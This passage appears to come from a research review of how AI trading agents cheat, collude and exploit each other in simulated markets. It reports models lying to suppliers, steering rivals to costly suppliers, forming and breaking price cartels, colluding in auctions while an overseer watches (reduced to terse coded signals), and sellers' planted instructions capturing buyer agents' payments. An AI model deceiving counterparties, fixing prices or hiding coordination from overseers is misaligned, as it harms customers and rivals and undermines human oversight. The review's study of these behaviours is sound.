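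Buyers paid little attention to the sellers' incentives in another version of the market, where sellers had to charge for the treatment they actually gave. Buyers could work out from the two prices which treatment was more profitable. A seller that charges $4 for the small treatment and $7 for the big one earns $2 on the first and $1 on the second, so it has reason to give everyone the small treatment. Sellers with no objective charged about these prices in single encounters, and every buyer accepted. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged about $5 and $9, which earned them $3 either way, and no buyer came. As it happens, those sellers also intended to cheat, although cheating would have gained them nothing, so the buyers avoided a loss by staying away.

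The human results come from a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The table compares repeated markets in which sellers could charge for a treatment they had not given and buyers could not recognise sellers from one round to the next.

| Sellers | Big problems left unsolved | Overcharging | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 79% | 5.35 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 61.5% | 4.66 |
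| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 99.4% | 3.95 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 1.7% | 3.8% | 4.37 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6.4% | 7.1% | 3.43 |

People cheated often too, and human buyers earned only 1.21 per round, also less than the 1.60 they would have earned by staying out. But people were less uniform than GPT-5.1 sellers, which cheated either almost always or almost never, depending on a single sentence in their instructions. When buyers could recognise sellers, human sellers left fewer big problems unsolved (64%) and overcharged less (62%). GPT-5.1 sellers with no objective also left fewer big problems unsolved (87%), but they overcharged more (100%). GPT-5.1 buyers also crowded towards the cheapest offer, and a seller with any customers served about three of the four buyers, compared with one or two among people.

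Income comparisons between these markets are less reliable. If sellers leave every big problem unsolved and the two kinds of problem are equally common, a market can earn at most about $12 per round on average. But markets earned about $15 when sellers maximised their own payoff and buyers could not recognise them, so small problems must have come up more than half the time. That raised the buyers' income. Erlei and Meub's finding that these buyers did worse when they could recognise sellers may therefore partly reflect which problems came up.

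### One seller with many names, and a price war nobody planned

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) includes both a deliberately designed exploiter and an unplanned disaster. The researchers first set up a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, in which a single deceptive agent controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. They designed the agent to sell only poor cars, advertise them as better ones, and give each identity a different writing style. When the share of positive ratings for one identity fell below 30%, the agent retired it and opened another with a starting score of 80%. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. It follows a fixed rule to carry out the re-entry trick described in Lei and colleagues' interviews.

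The fraudster did not do especially well, taking less than 5% of the market's revenue with three identities and 10–17% with nine of the twelve, depending on the buyers' model. As the fraud spread, buyers went from about ten bids per step to six, so honest trade probably suffered too. The false identities' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers kept nearly perfect ones, but ordinary buyers did not use this difference consistently. The experiment measures how much harm a fraudster can do, but it gives no evidence that one would appear on its own, since every fraudulent seller was following the researchers' design.

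In the other market, which had no fraudster, five firms sold the same good to about 30 shoppers a day for a simulated year. Each firm paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. Each shopper compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. Karten and colleagues told a corrected version of the firms never to sell below cost. They publish the instructions for that version but not those for the ordinary firms.

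| Model running all five firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling at a loss, and the one firm left then raised its price. The GPT-5.4 firms followed a similar pattern, while the Claude firms settled on a price that kept all five in business. Each percentage is based on only 15 firms, from three runs of the market.

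Undercutting below cost resembles a money pump in that a firm repeatedly makes trades that leave it poorer than if it had refused them. But nobody was exploiting an inconsistency, and the gains went to shoppers who bought the cheapest item they saw. A firm may also sell at a loss temporarily to try to outlast its rivals, as one Gemini firm did in most runs. Bankruptcy is not a reliable sign of selling below cost. When shoppers could see all five prices, more than 65% of firms failed even after Karten and colleagues told them all to keep their prices above cost. The cheapest firm would have taken every sale each day, while the others still owed their overheads.

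### Vending machines that make pacts

In the experiments of Lei and colleagues and of Erlei and Meub, cheating was one of a few moves the designers provided. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, gives its agents much more freedom. In its Vending-Bench test, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, which includes finding suppliers, haggling with them, setting prices and dealing with complaints. BusinessDay reported that agents were told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance after one year.

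In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. According to TechFeed, they can email one another, trade and transfer money. They know their rivals are AI agents but not which models those rivals run on, because each agent has a human pseudonym.

The early results came from Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. In an email quoted by Inc., it proposed to its rivals prices of $2.50 for snacks and soft drinks and $3.00 for water. It also steered them towards expensive suppliers while keeping its own cheap ones secret. Claude World, a fan site, reports that the model got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had actually bought from other suppliers too, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

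These acts have different victims. A price-fixing pact costs the simulated customers money and can benefit every agent that joins it. The false story cost a supplier money. Steering rivals to expensive suppliers is the clearest case of one trading agent profiting at the expense of others, and it depended on the rivals not knowing what the cheap suppliers charged.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the Claude models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all used deceptive and power-seeking tactics. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often, and it made less money. The company found no cases of deception by Opus 4.8.

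Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deception returned with Claude Fable 5. The model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to turn a rival into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices, and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start price-fixing. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

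The July 2026 round included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They began to coordinate prices once they learned that their machines would compete on the same street. According to Vending Times, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. By selling below the agreed price, an agent can take customers from rivals that still keep to it.

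It is not clear that the cheating earned the agents more money. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in that round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Some press reports, including TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), credit Opus 5 with a record $11,182 in the competition, but that was its average when it ran a machine alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, said that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in an earlier round with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds (Blockchain.News, *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*, 2026). These few rounds each involved different models, so they can't establish whether honest agents earn more.

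### Did the instructions cause the cheating?

The researchers may have caused the cheating by telling agents to make as much money as possible. Telling an agent to do whatever it takes is close to giving it permission to cheat. The agents may also have recognised the setting as a game, and a person who bluffs at poker is not necessarily dishonest in business. These experiments don't show how the same agents would treat real customers.

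Erlei and Meub's results support part of the objection. Adding one sentence about fairness reduced the share of big problems left unsolved from almost 100% to under 2%, so instructions can largely determine whether GPT-5.1 cheats. But sellers given no objective behaved much like those told to maximise their own payoff, so the cheating did not require an order to pursue profit. The sellers without an objective had still been told that they were playing for payoffs and had no legal duty to solve the problem, and GPT-5.1 may therefore have treated any permitted move as fair.

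Models also behave differently under the same instructions. Opus 4.8 gave up most of the tactics that Opus 4.6 had used in the same test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the price war that ruined most of the Gemini firms. Cheating seems to depend on both the model and its instructions, so an owner could reduce it by changing either one.

A profit instruction is also realistic, since a firm that puts an agent in charge of sales will probably tell it to earn money. Most firms would also tell it to obey the law and not lie to customers. The experiments described here mostly left that out, so they may overstate how often a carefully instructed agent would cheat. But even if only some owners are careless or unscrupulous, a population of trading agents will contain exploiters, and those owners would not have to describe any particular trick.

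In all these cases, the cheating agent exploited something its victim could not see or had wrongly trusted, such as an item's quality, the treatment given, or a rival's promise. None of these studies reports an agent looking for inconsistencies in another agent's preferences. The agents had easier ways to make money, and their designers had not given them counterparts with known preference cycles.

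Short horizons could also encourage cheating, because an agent has less reason to protect its reputation when the market will soon close. But GPT-5.1 sellers with no objective or a selfish one cheated about as much early in the 16 rounds as late, and Lei and colleagues' sellers did not all switch to low quality in the last round. The vending agents also broke pacts during a year-long simulation.

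If agents know which round is the last and all expect cheating in it, backward induction removes the reward for honesty in every earlier round. Erlei and Meub's markets, like the others, had a fixed length. Giving a market a small chance of closing after each round would remove that argument for cheating, and running the same models in both kinds of market would show how much a known end date matters.

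## Do AI agents in auctions compete, collude or extract from each other?

An auction prevents most of the tricks described so far. Everyone trades the same good, so no seller can misdescribe it, and an agent's main decision is what price to name. Agents can still harm each other by colluding on prices, or by using what they know about the other side to demand more.

### The competitive price

In a double auction, such as a stock exchange, several buyers and several sellers name prices. A buyer's price is a bid and a seller's is an ask, and a buyer and seller can trade when the bid is at least as high as the ask.

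Suppose three buyers value an item at $10, $8 and $5, and three sellers can each supply one, at costs of $3, $6 and $9. At a price of $4, all three buyers would want one but only one seller would sell, so the buyers would bid the price up. At $9.50, three sellers would compete for one buyer and push the price down. At $7, two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell. Economists call such a price competitive, and here any price from $6 to $8 qualifies. The $10 and $8 buyers then get their items from the $3 and $6 sellers. The total surplus, which is the buyers' values minus the sellers' costs, is $18 − $9 = $9, the most this market can produce.

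No trader has to know any of this in advance. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith ran double auctions among people who each knew only their own limit price, and within a few rounds prices settled close to the competitive one.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* repeated Smith's experiment with language models. Its market has 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and each side's reservation prices run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The competitive price is $2.00, with six trades a round. The sixth trade is between a buyer and a seller who both value the good at $2.00, so it adds no surplus, and five well-chosen trades can collect the full $7.50. In each of five rounds, the software called on agents at random, up to 300 times, to post a price or hold back. The agents could see past offers but could not send messages. The study ran each model ten times.

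| Traders | Trades, round 1 → 5 | Average price, round 1 → 5 | Spread of prices around $2.00, round 1 → 5 | Share of surplus realised, round 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 47% → 67% |
| Smith's human traders | 5 → 6 | $1.80 → $2.03 | 11.8% → 3.5% | not given |

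None of the models fully converged. GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest, came closest, and only its prices drew together the way the human prices did. The human figures are whole numbers and probably come from one session, so they are a rougher benchmark than the averages beside them. Still, the human prices were less scattered at the start than any model's and ended far closer to $2.00.

GPT-5.4 did badly because its agents improved on the standing offer by a cent at a time and waited to trade until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. At a cent per turn, closing a gap of $1 takes 100 of the 300 turns. In the fourth round, these markets produced only 36% of the available surplus, or about $2.70 of the $7.50, and no agent received the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents would accept the other side's price when the gap was still about 50 cents.

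A counterpart could also have learned a GPT-5.4 agent's limit by posting first. Whichever side posted first usually asked for a good profit, and in every case but one, the agents on the other side then opened at exactly their reservation prices. They could have started with a better price for themselves and revised it later. GPT-5.4 mini partly reversed this pattern, so it is not a general rule.

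Language models may do better against simpler software. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), simulated households traded electricity in repeated double auctions. Language-model bidders traded more and earned more surplus in the early stages than a rule that learned good prices by trial and error, an advantage equivalent to about 40 days of trading. Sellers also tended to escalate their prices.

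### Sellers who can talk to each other

Competition can fail because traders bargain clumsily, or because the traders on one side agree not to compete. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) looked for such agreements in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Five buyers valued a lot of metal at $100 each, five sellers had costs of $80, and each could trade one lot in each of 30 rounds. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in some sessions. They were instructed to secure the greatest profit for their company.

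In half of the first experiment, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and the prompt did not suggest what to use it for. A second language model read the sellers' private planning, but not their messages, and scored it from 1 (no coordination) to 4 (high coordination). Sellers who could send messages scored clearly higher. Their asks were also higher and grew more alike as the session went on. In the first round, one seller proposed that they hold firm and avoid undercutting each other.

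In another experiment, some sellers received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission any seller that did not keep up healthy profit margins. Others learned that an overseer was reading their messages and would revoke their licences for collusion. If the overseer caught them colluding, they could send no more than five characters at a time.

| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
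|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Pressure from superiors raised prices far more than the chance to talk did, and the overseer had almost no effect on prices when that pressure was present. Some sellers whose messages were limited to five characters sent "wait" or a downward arrow.

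Yet the sellers who could talk earned less. Dividing each total by the average profit per sale gives an estimate of roughly 43 trades out of a possible 150 with messages, 80 without, and 23 under pressure from the chief executive. If all 150 trades had taken place at $90, the sellers would have made $1,500. Their cartel kept prices up mostly by making few sales. Profits varied a lot between sessions, and the ranges for the first two rows overlap, so it is safer to conclude that talking did not help the sellers than that it hurt them.

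How much of this counts as collusion is less certain. Agrawal and colleagues count any price over $90 as above the competitive level, because $90 is halfway between cost and value. But at every price from $80 to $100, five buyers want to buy and five sellers want to sell, so supply and demand do not single out $90, and a price slightly above it is weak evidence of collusion. They also read one-cent cuts in a stalled market as a possible signal between sellers. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, agents that could not communicate moved in one-cent steps most of the time, and that team warns against treating either sign as proof of collusion. The planning notes and messages are better evidence, because a seller who writes about keeping the coalition disciplined is describing collusion directly.

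A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes similar collusion in smaller markets of three buyers and three sellers over eight rounds. The prompts explained how to send messages and allowed agents to stay silent, but cartels still formed. The report is informal, but it supports the controlled experiment's finding that a private channel is enough for agents to collude.

### Price-fixing without a word

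Models can also keep prices high without communicating. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, a platform posted payouts in repeated auctions and bidders chose when to accept. Language models held out for more than the competitive price when there were few bidders, but went back to competing as the number of bidders grew.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows most clearly who gains from whom, though it studied posted prices instead of an auction. Four firms set prices at the same time for 200 periods, each run by the cheapest current model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Each unit cost $1.00 to supply. Competing firms would charge $1.33, while four firms acting as one would charge $2.05. When every firm ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the firms captured 79% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek.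 The GPT-5 nano firms captured none, because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

When the models shared a market, Gemini started and settled at the highest price, and it earned the least of the three models that colluded. The others priced a few cents below it and took its customers. Firms have an incentive to undercut. If three firms charge $2.05 and the fourth drops to $1.50, the fourth's profit per period rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each other firm's profit falls to 0.08. Once prices had settled, Gemini lowered its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts.

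Here rivals profited period after period from a stable habit of Gemini's, without having to look for it. But Gemini sold every unit above cost, so it was not being money-pumped.

This kind of collusion is easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient agents of the same kind kept prices up, but an instruction to avoid tacit collusion, without advice on how, lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05 when the cost was about $1. Mixing different agents also weakened collusion in that study, except when they differed only in size, because a large model could lead and a small one follow. Lee found that mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion and that the effect depended on which models were mixed.

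### Showing agents the other side's limits

To exploit another agent, an agent has to know something about it. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with such knowledge by giving it to them. The study ran ten recent models through 30 small double auctions, each with three buyers and three sellers that all ran on the same model. Every agent submitted one sealed price in a single round. The auctioneer paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on until a bid was lower than its ask. Each pair traded halfway between its two prices.

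In one version, each agent knew its own value or cost and how buyers and sellers ranked within their own groups. In the other, agents also saw everyone's exact values and costs.

| Model | Surplus realised, rankings only | Surplus realised, exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

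Nine of the ten models did worse with exact values. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The first example in this section shows how the surplus can disappear when traders know each other's limits. With only a rough idea of those limits, the buyers might bid $9, $7.50 and $5 and the sellers ask $4, $6.50 and $9. The first two pairs trade, at $6.50 and $7, and together gain the whole $9 of surplus. If everyone can see the limits, the buyer with a $10 limit sees that her likely partner would sell for anything over $3, and bids $6.40. The seller with a $3 limit sees that his likely partner would pay almost $10, and asks $7.60. If the others reason in the same way, the highest bid is below the lowest ask and nobody trades.

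The experiment supports this. With exact values, sellers in every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. The bids and asks still ranked the agents in the right order, and the markets would have yielded over 99% of the surplus for every model if every profitable pair had traded. Losses were worst where the potential gains from trade were large, because the agents had more to compete for.

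Agents that reason well could also get this result. If a buyer and a seller know each other's limits and must name prices at the same time, any price between the limits is an equilibrium if both name it, but they have no basis for choosing one. Each of these auctions also ran only once, so no agent could learn that it had been too greedy. The effect also appeared when different models faced each other. In all six pairings of four models, the auctions did 5 to 15 percentage points worse with exact values.

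### When the other side says yes

The failed auctions might suggest that agents who know a counterpart's limit overreach and drive it away. One-to-one bargaining in the same study went differently. A buyer and a seller took turns to propose a price, with two, four or six messages between them. Erdogan and colleagues scored each agreement by how evenly it divided the surplus:

score = 4 × (buyer's share) × (seller's share)

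Agents who knew each other's exact limits reached deals more often than agents who knew only that a profitable price existed, but their deals were far more lopsided. An even split scores 1, a 70–30 split 0.84 and a 94–6 split about 0.23. With four messages, GPT-5.1 agents went from 70% agreement to 93.3% when they knew the limits, and their average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, Grok 4.7 agents went from 80% agreement to 100%, and their score fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

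When a negotiation had only two messages, one agent proposed and the other could only accept or refuse, and the proposer took nearly all the surplus. GPT-5.1 sellers with exact information got 97.3% of it when they proposed and 0.4% when they responded. Longer conversations usually made the split more even. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two worst performers in the auctions, divided the surplus almost equally when it had six messages, which suggests that its auctions failed because there was no chance to reply.

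Agents in a barter game also demanded more when they knew more. In an example market built the same way, agent A holds two units of X and one of Y, and B holds one of X and two of Y. A values X at 40 and Y at 60, while B has a much stronger preference, valuing X at 90 and Y at 10.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two X for two Y | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| One X for two Y | 80 | 70 | 150 |

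If A knows only that B prefers X, an even swap is the natural proposal. If A knows how strongly B prefers X, A can hold out for two Y in return for one X, which doubles A's gain but reduces B's by more than A gains from holding out. In markets where B had the better opportunity to do this, showing GPT-6 Sol agents exact values raised B's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum and lowered A's by 22.5. Other models used the same information to find better trades for both sides. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, went from capturing 72.1% of the available gains to 85.6%.

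### What this means for an exploiter

Most of these agents immediately raised their demands when they were told a counterpart's limits. The barter prompt may have encouraged this, since it told agents to work out what each trade was worth to the other side, but the auction prompt only asked them to maximize their expected payoff. An agent that learned of another's preference cycle would probably use that too. Erdogan and colleagues did not test this, because all the values they disclosed were consistent.

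The collapse of trade in the sealed auctions doesn't show that agents would resist a money pump. A money pump ends at the first trade that fails, but these trades failed because both sides named greedy prices at once and the prices didn't meet, not because anyone turned down an offer. The bargaining game with two messages is much closer to the example in the first section, where the dean made an offer and waited for the candidate's answer. A money pump requires an agent that accepts anything better than nothing, and in that game the responding agents often accepted a very small share, as their instructions to maximise their own payoff implied they should.

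In the bargaining game, sellers in all ten models did better when they alone knew both sides' limits and spoke first than when both sides knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer spoke first, the same knowledge left sellers no better off in nine of the ten models. So a counterpart profits from knowing an agent's limit mainly when it also makes the offers, as the exploiter in a money pump does.

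In 13 of 180 negotiations in which it did not know the other side's exact limit, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a deal that would have lost it money, such as paying 55 for something it valued at 41.4. The software blocked these trades. In 11 of the 13, the model recommended refusing in the explanation it wrote alongside its decision. It had to give the decision before the explanation, so it may have committed itself before doing the sum. It never tried to accept a losing deal when it could see both limits.

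An exploiter would need restraint, though, and these agents showed little. Suppose the candidate would pay up to $50 for each exchange of contracts. A dean who charges $20 collects $60 per cycle of three exchanges and can start again, and one who knows the limit might charge $49 and collect $147. A dean who asks for $51 loses that fee and every later one. In six-message bargaining with exact information, 17 of 30 negotiations between GPT-5.1 agents reached a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, and in 13 of those the agent making it asked for more than in its previous offer.

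## Would exploiting an agent's inconsistency pay?

An agent that knew of another agent's inconsistency would exploit it only if the gain were worth the effort. The gain depends on how much the inconsistent agent will stake, how many rivals are competing for the same money, and whether other agents have the same flaw.

### Twenty-one cents on a hundred dollars

Andrews and Sarkar calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by treating a model's stated probabilities as odds. Nobody could trade on those forecasts, so the profit figures only illustrate the scale.

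Against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the fifteen models tested, the average profit was 0.0021 per unit staked. A bettor would make about 21 cents on $100 of bets and about $2,100 on $1 million. Against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, the average profit was 0.199 per unit, or about $20 on $100 and $199,000 on $1 million.

This profit grows with the stakes, so it is limited by how much the victim will bet. An agent with $100 to spend, like those in Project Deal, can lose little in one round. But each bet settles after one trading day, so a bettor who staked $100 every trading day for a year would make about $52. That is an excellent return on $100, but the agent would have to keep offering bad odds for 250 days without its owner noticing.

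Finding the inconsistency also costs the bettor money, because she must ask 14 questions about each share. At a cent per question, she would spend 14 of her 21 cents of profit on a $100 bet, though 14 cents would be negligible on a $1 million bet. She may also have to wait for her profit. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a trading day two years away, the guaranteed profit rose to 0.0080, but a bettor who had to set aside $100 as security would wait two years to collect 80 cents.

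Traders who quote prices normally charge a margin, and a small one would protect a fairly coherent agent. If the agent sells each bet for m more than its stated probability and buys for m less, the bettor loses m on every unit she stakes. A guaranteed profit of L per unit then falls to L − m, and disappears once m reaches L. A margin of one cent on bets that pay $1 would have removed the guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B on 94 of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 would have needed a margin of about 20 cents on average, which few honest customers would accept.

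Exploiting an agent's inconsistency often pays less than other ways of taking its money. In Bansal and colleagues' marketplace, sellers who planted instructions in their descriptions received every payment from three of the six models.

| Method | Victim | Gain on $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch book | GPT-OSS-120B | $0.21 |
| Dutch book | Mistral Small 3.2 | About $20 |
| Selling through Claude Opus 4.5 instead of Haiku 4.5 | Buyers in Project Deal | About $13 |
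| Planted instruction | GPT-4o | Up to $100, if the seller delivers nothing |
| Planted instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost nothing |

The $100 is the total stake in the betting rows and the buyer's spending in the others, so the amounts are only roughly comparable. An exploiter would have little reason to use a Dutch book against an agent that obeys planted instructions, but incoherence may be one of the few weaknesses left in an agent that ignores them. A bet at odds both sides accepted is also much less likely than planted instructions to lead to legal action against the exploiter.

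### What a shopper's inconsistency is worth

Economists have put a price on the inconsistency of human shoppers, using cases like the earlier one of apples and loaves. The agent there spent $10 on each of two days, although each day the other day's basket cost only $8, so a dealer could gain $4 by buying each basket when it was cheap. The money-pump index divides this gain by what the agent spent. If p and p′ are the two days' prices, x and x′ the baskets, and p·x the cost of basket x at prices p, then

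index = [p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] ÷ [p·x + p′·x′]

Here it is (2 + 2) ÷ (10 + 10), or 20%.

The agent would have paid $20 at the shop anyway, so the dealer does not make it poorer, and an owner who compared its bills before and after the dealer arrived would see no change. The index measures what the agent could have saved by buying the same two baskets in the opposite order.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, calculated the index for 494 American households. They grouped records of the households' food purchases at four grocery stores from June 1991 to June 1993 into 26 four-week periods. Of the 494 households, 396 made at least one set of choices that no single ranking could explain. The average index for these violations was about 6%, or $12.80 of the $213 that a household spent on food in an average month.

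That sum is small, and the true one may be smaller, because Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices and some shoppers paid less with coupons. When they allowed for price errors as large as the coupons suggested, their test did not reject consistent preferences for any household. The test is conservative by design, but it rejected even 5% of cases only after they cut the assumed errors to a fifth of that size.

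Only three or four in 494 simulated shoppers who chose baskets at random violated the rule, so the random shoppers looked more consistent than real ones. An AI agent could pass the same test without settled preferences, and an exploiter would then find nothing stable to use.

The typical household had two violations between pairs of periods. At 6% of two months' spending, each would be worth about $26, so a dealer could have made roughly $50 from such a household in two years. The dealer, whom Echenique and colleagues call a fictional character, would have had to store and deliver the groceries and know in advance what the household would buy.

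The exploiter may need less foresight than this suggests. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, consider an exploiter who cannot predict any single purchase and knows only how often each set of prices occurs and how often the customer buys each basket. They prove that in the long run she earns as much per purchase as someone who could see the future. Their totals are also higher than those of Echenique and colleagues, because they count every profitable reordering of the purchases instead of averaging over separate cycles.

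The calculation need not be difficult either, though learning how the customer behaves is harder. An exploiter needs only a profitable set of trades, and Lanier and colleagues prove that the largest total gain equals another measure of irrationality, which a linear program can compute. The exploiter doesn't need the mean or median money pump index, which Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, showed are impractical to compute for large datasets. Twenty-six periods alone allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles.

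### When exploiters compete

An exploiter who finds a profitable inconsistency may soon have rivals. Laibson's *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018) describes a man who believes eating an apple will save his life and would pay $10 million for one. His mistake costs him nothing, because many sellers compete and he pays the ordinary price. If he believes only one farm's apples will save him, the farmer can charge him almost anything.

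In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved a theorem based on this idea. They show that no consumer in a competitive economy takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she owns, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. Economists call such a series a Dutch book even when it involves no bets.

The theorem covers people whose preferences change with time. In Laibson's example, a consumer owns 3 units of goods for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after, and a unit costs the same on every day. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she consumes on the three days, her utility today is

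ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

She therefore wants equal amounts on the second and third days. Tomorrow her utility will be ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, so she will want twice as much on the second day as on the third, a change she does not foresee. A monopolist can sell her an even split today and an uneven one tomorrow, each time on terms she only just accepts.

| | With a monopolist | With competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
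| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The monopolist ends up with a third of a unit, nearly 6% of the consumer's goods, and the consumer has less on every day than she started with. If dealers compete, they offer better terms until they earn nothing, so the consumer still changes her mind and trades twice, but she gets her original goods back. Even a monopolist could not profit from a consumer who foresaw her own change of mind.

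Competition protects what she owns, but not necessarily her welfare. Suppose she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units. Competing dealers will again take her to 3, 2 and 1. She still has six units, but by her preferences on each of the three days, she would rather have kept her original goods.

The theorem does not strictly cover the dean's candidate, because her preferences form a cycle at a single moment and no utility function can represent such a cycle. But the same reasoning applies to her, because rival deans would undercut one another's fees until she paid only pennies to go around the cycle. Laibson and Yariv note that the absence of Dutch books does not show whether people's preferences are consistent, so we could infer little about the agents in a market from seeing no one exploit them.

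### Where competition may not protect an AI agent

The theorem assumes a competitive market and preferences that are separable over time, meaning that what the consumer has on one day does not affect how much she values goods on another. An agent that books a flight for Monday and a hotel for Tuesday violates separability, because the hotel is worthless without the flight. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives a different condition that also rules out Dutch books in a market.

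Yariv and Laibson, in the 2004 version of *Safety in Markets*, found that Dutch books become plausible when trading is costly, but only against people who misjudge their own future behaviour. An AI agent whose choices depend on how a counterpart words an offer may well misjudge its future behaviour too.

Competition fails most obviously when one platform controls which dealers an agent can meet. That platform could run the money pump itself or sell one dealer the exclusive right to run it. Even on an open platform, competition helps an agent only if it compares offers. Most of the buyers' agents in Bansal and colleagues' marketplace paid for the first proposal they received, so a cheaper dealer who answered second would usually have lost the sale.

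Competition also does little to protect an agent that sets its own prices. A bettor who can bet at the agent's stated probabilities has no reason to offer it better odds. Ten rival bettors would race to place the same bets, and the agent would lose as much as it would to one bettor, or more if it let all ten bet. To benefit from the competition, it would have to ask the bettors for quotes and pick the best.

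An agent may also sign a contract that ties it to one supplier. *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, by Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, describes borrowers who slightly overestimate their self-control. Competing lenders offer exclusive loans that look cheap to a borrower who expects to repay early, but when the time comes she puts off repayment and pays much more. Competition leaves the lenders with no profit, but she still borrows too much. Unlike Laibson and Yariv's consumer, who can trade with anyone on the second day, she is tied to her lender.

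Hidden fees can also survive competition. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to run, and half of the customers fail to avoid $60 in hidden fees. Competing banks will cut the advertised price to $70. Careless customers pay $130 and careful ones pay $70, so the banks break even. A rival that charged $100 with no hidden fees would attract no customers. The careful customers already pay less, and any careless customer who learned about the fees would do better to stay and avoid them. Laibson calls this the curse of education.

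The banks can keep some of the gain. If the account cost only $20 to run, competition would push the advertised price to −$10, so the banks would be paying people to open accounts. Heidhues and colleagues point out that this would attract people who want only the money. The banks therefore hold the price higher and keep the difference. AI agents could open accounts in bulk and avoid every fee, which might make banks even less willing to cut the advertised price.

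Both cases depend partly on a false belief about fees or one's own future behavior, but the point about prices also applies to an inconsistent agent. Its owner may lose money even if no exploiter in the market makes a profit, because the gain goes to other customers.

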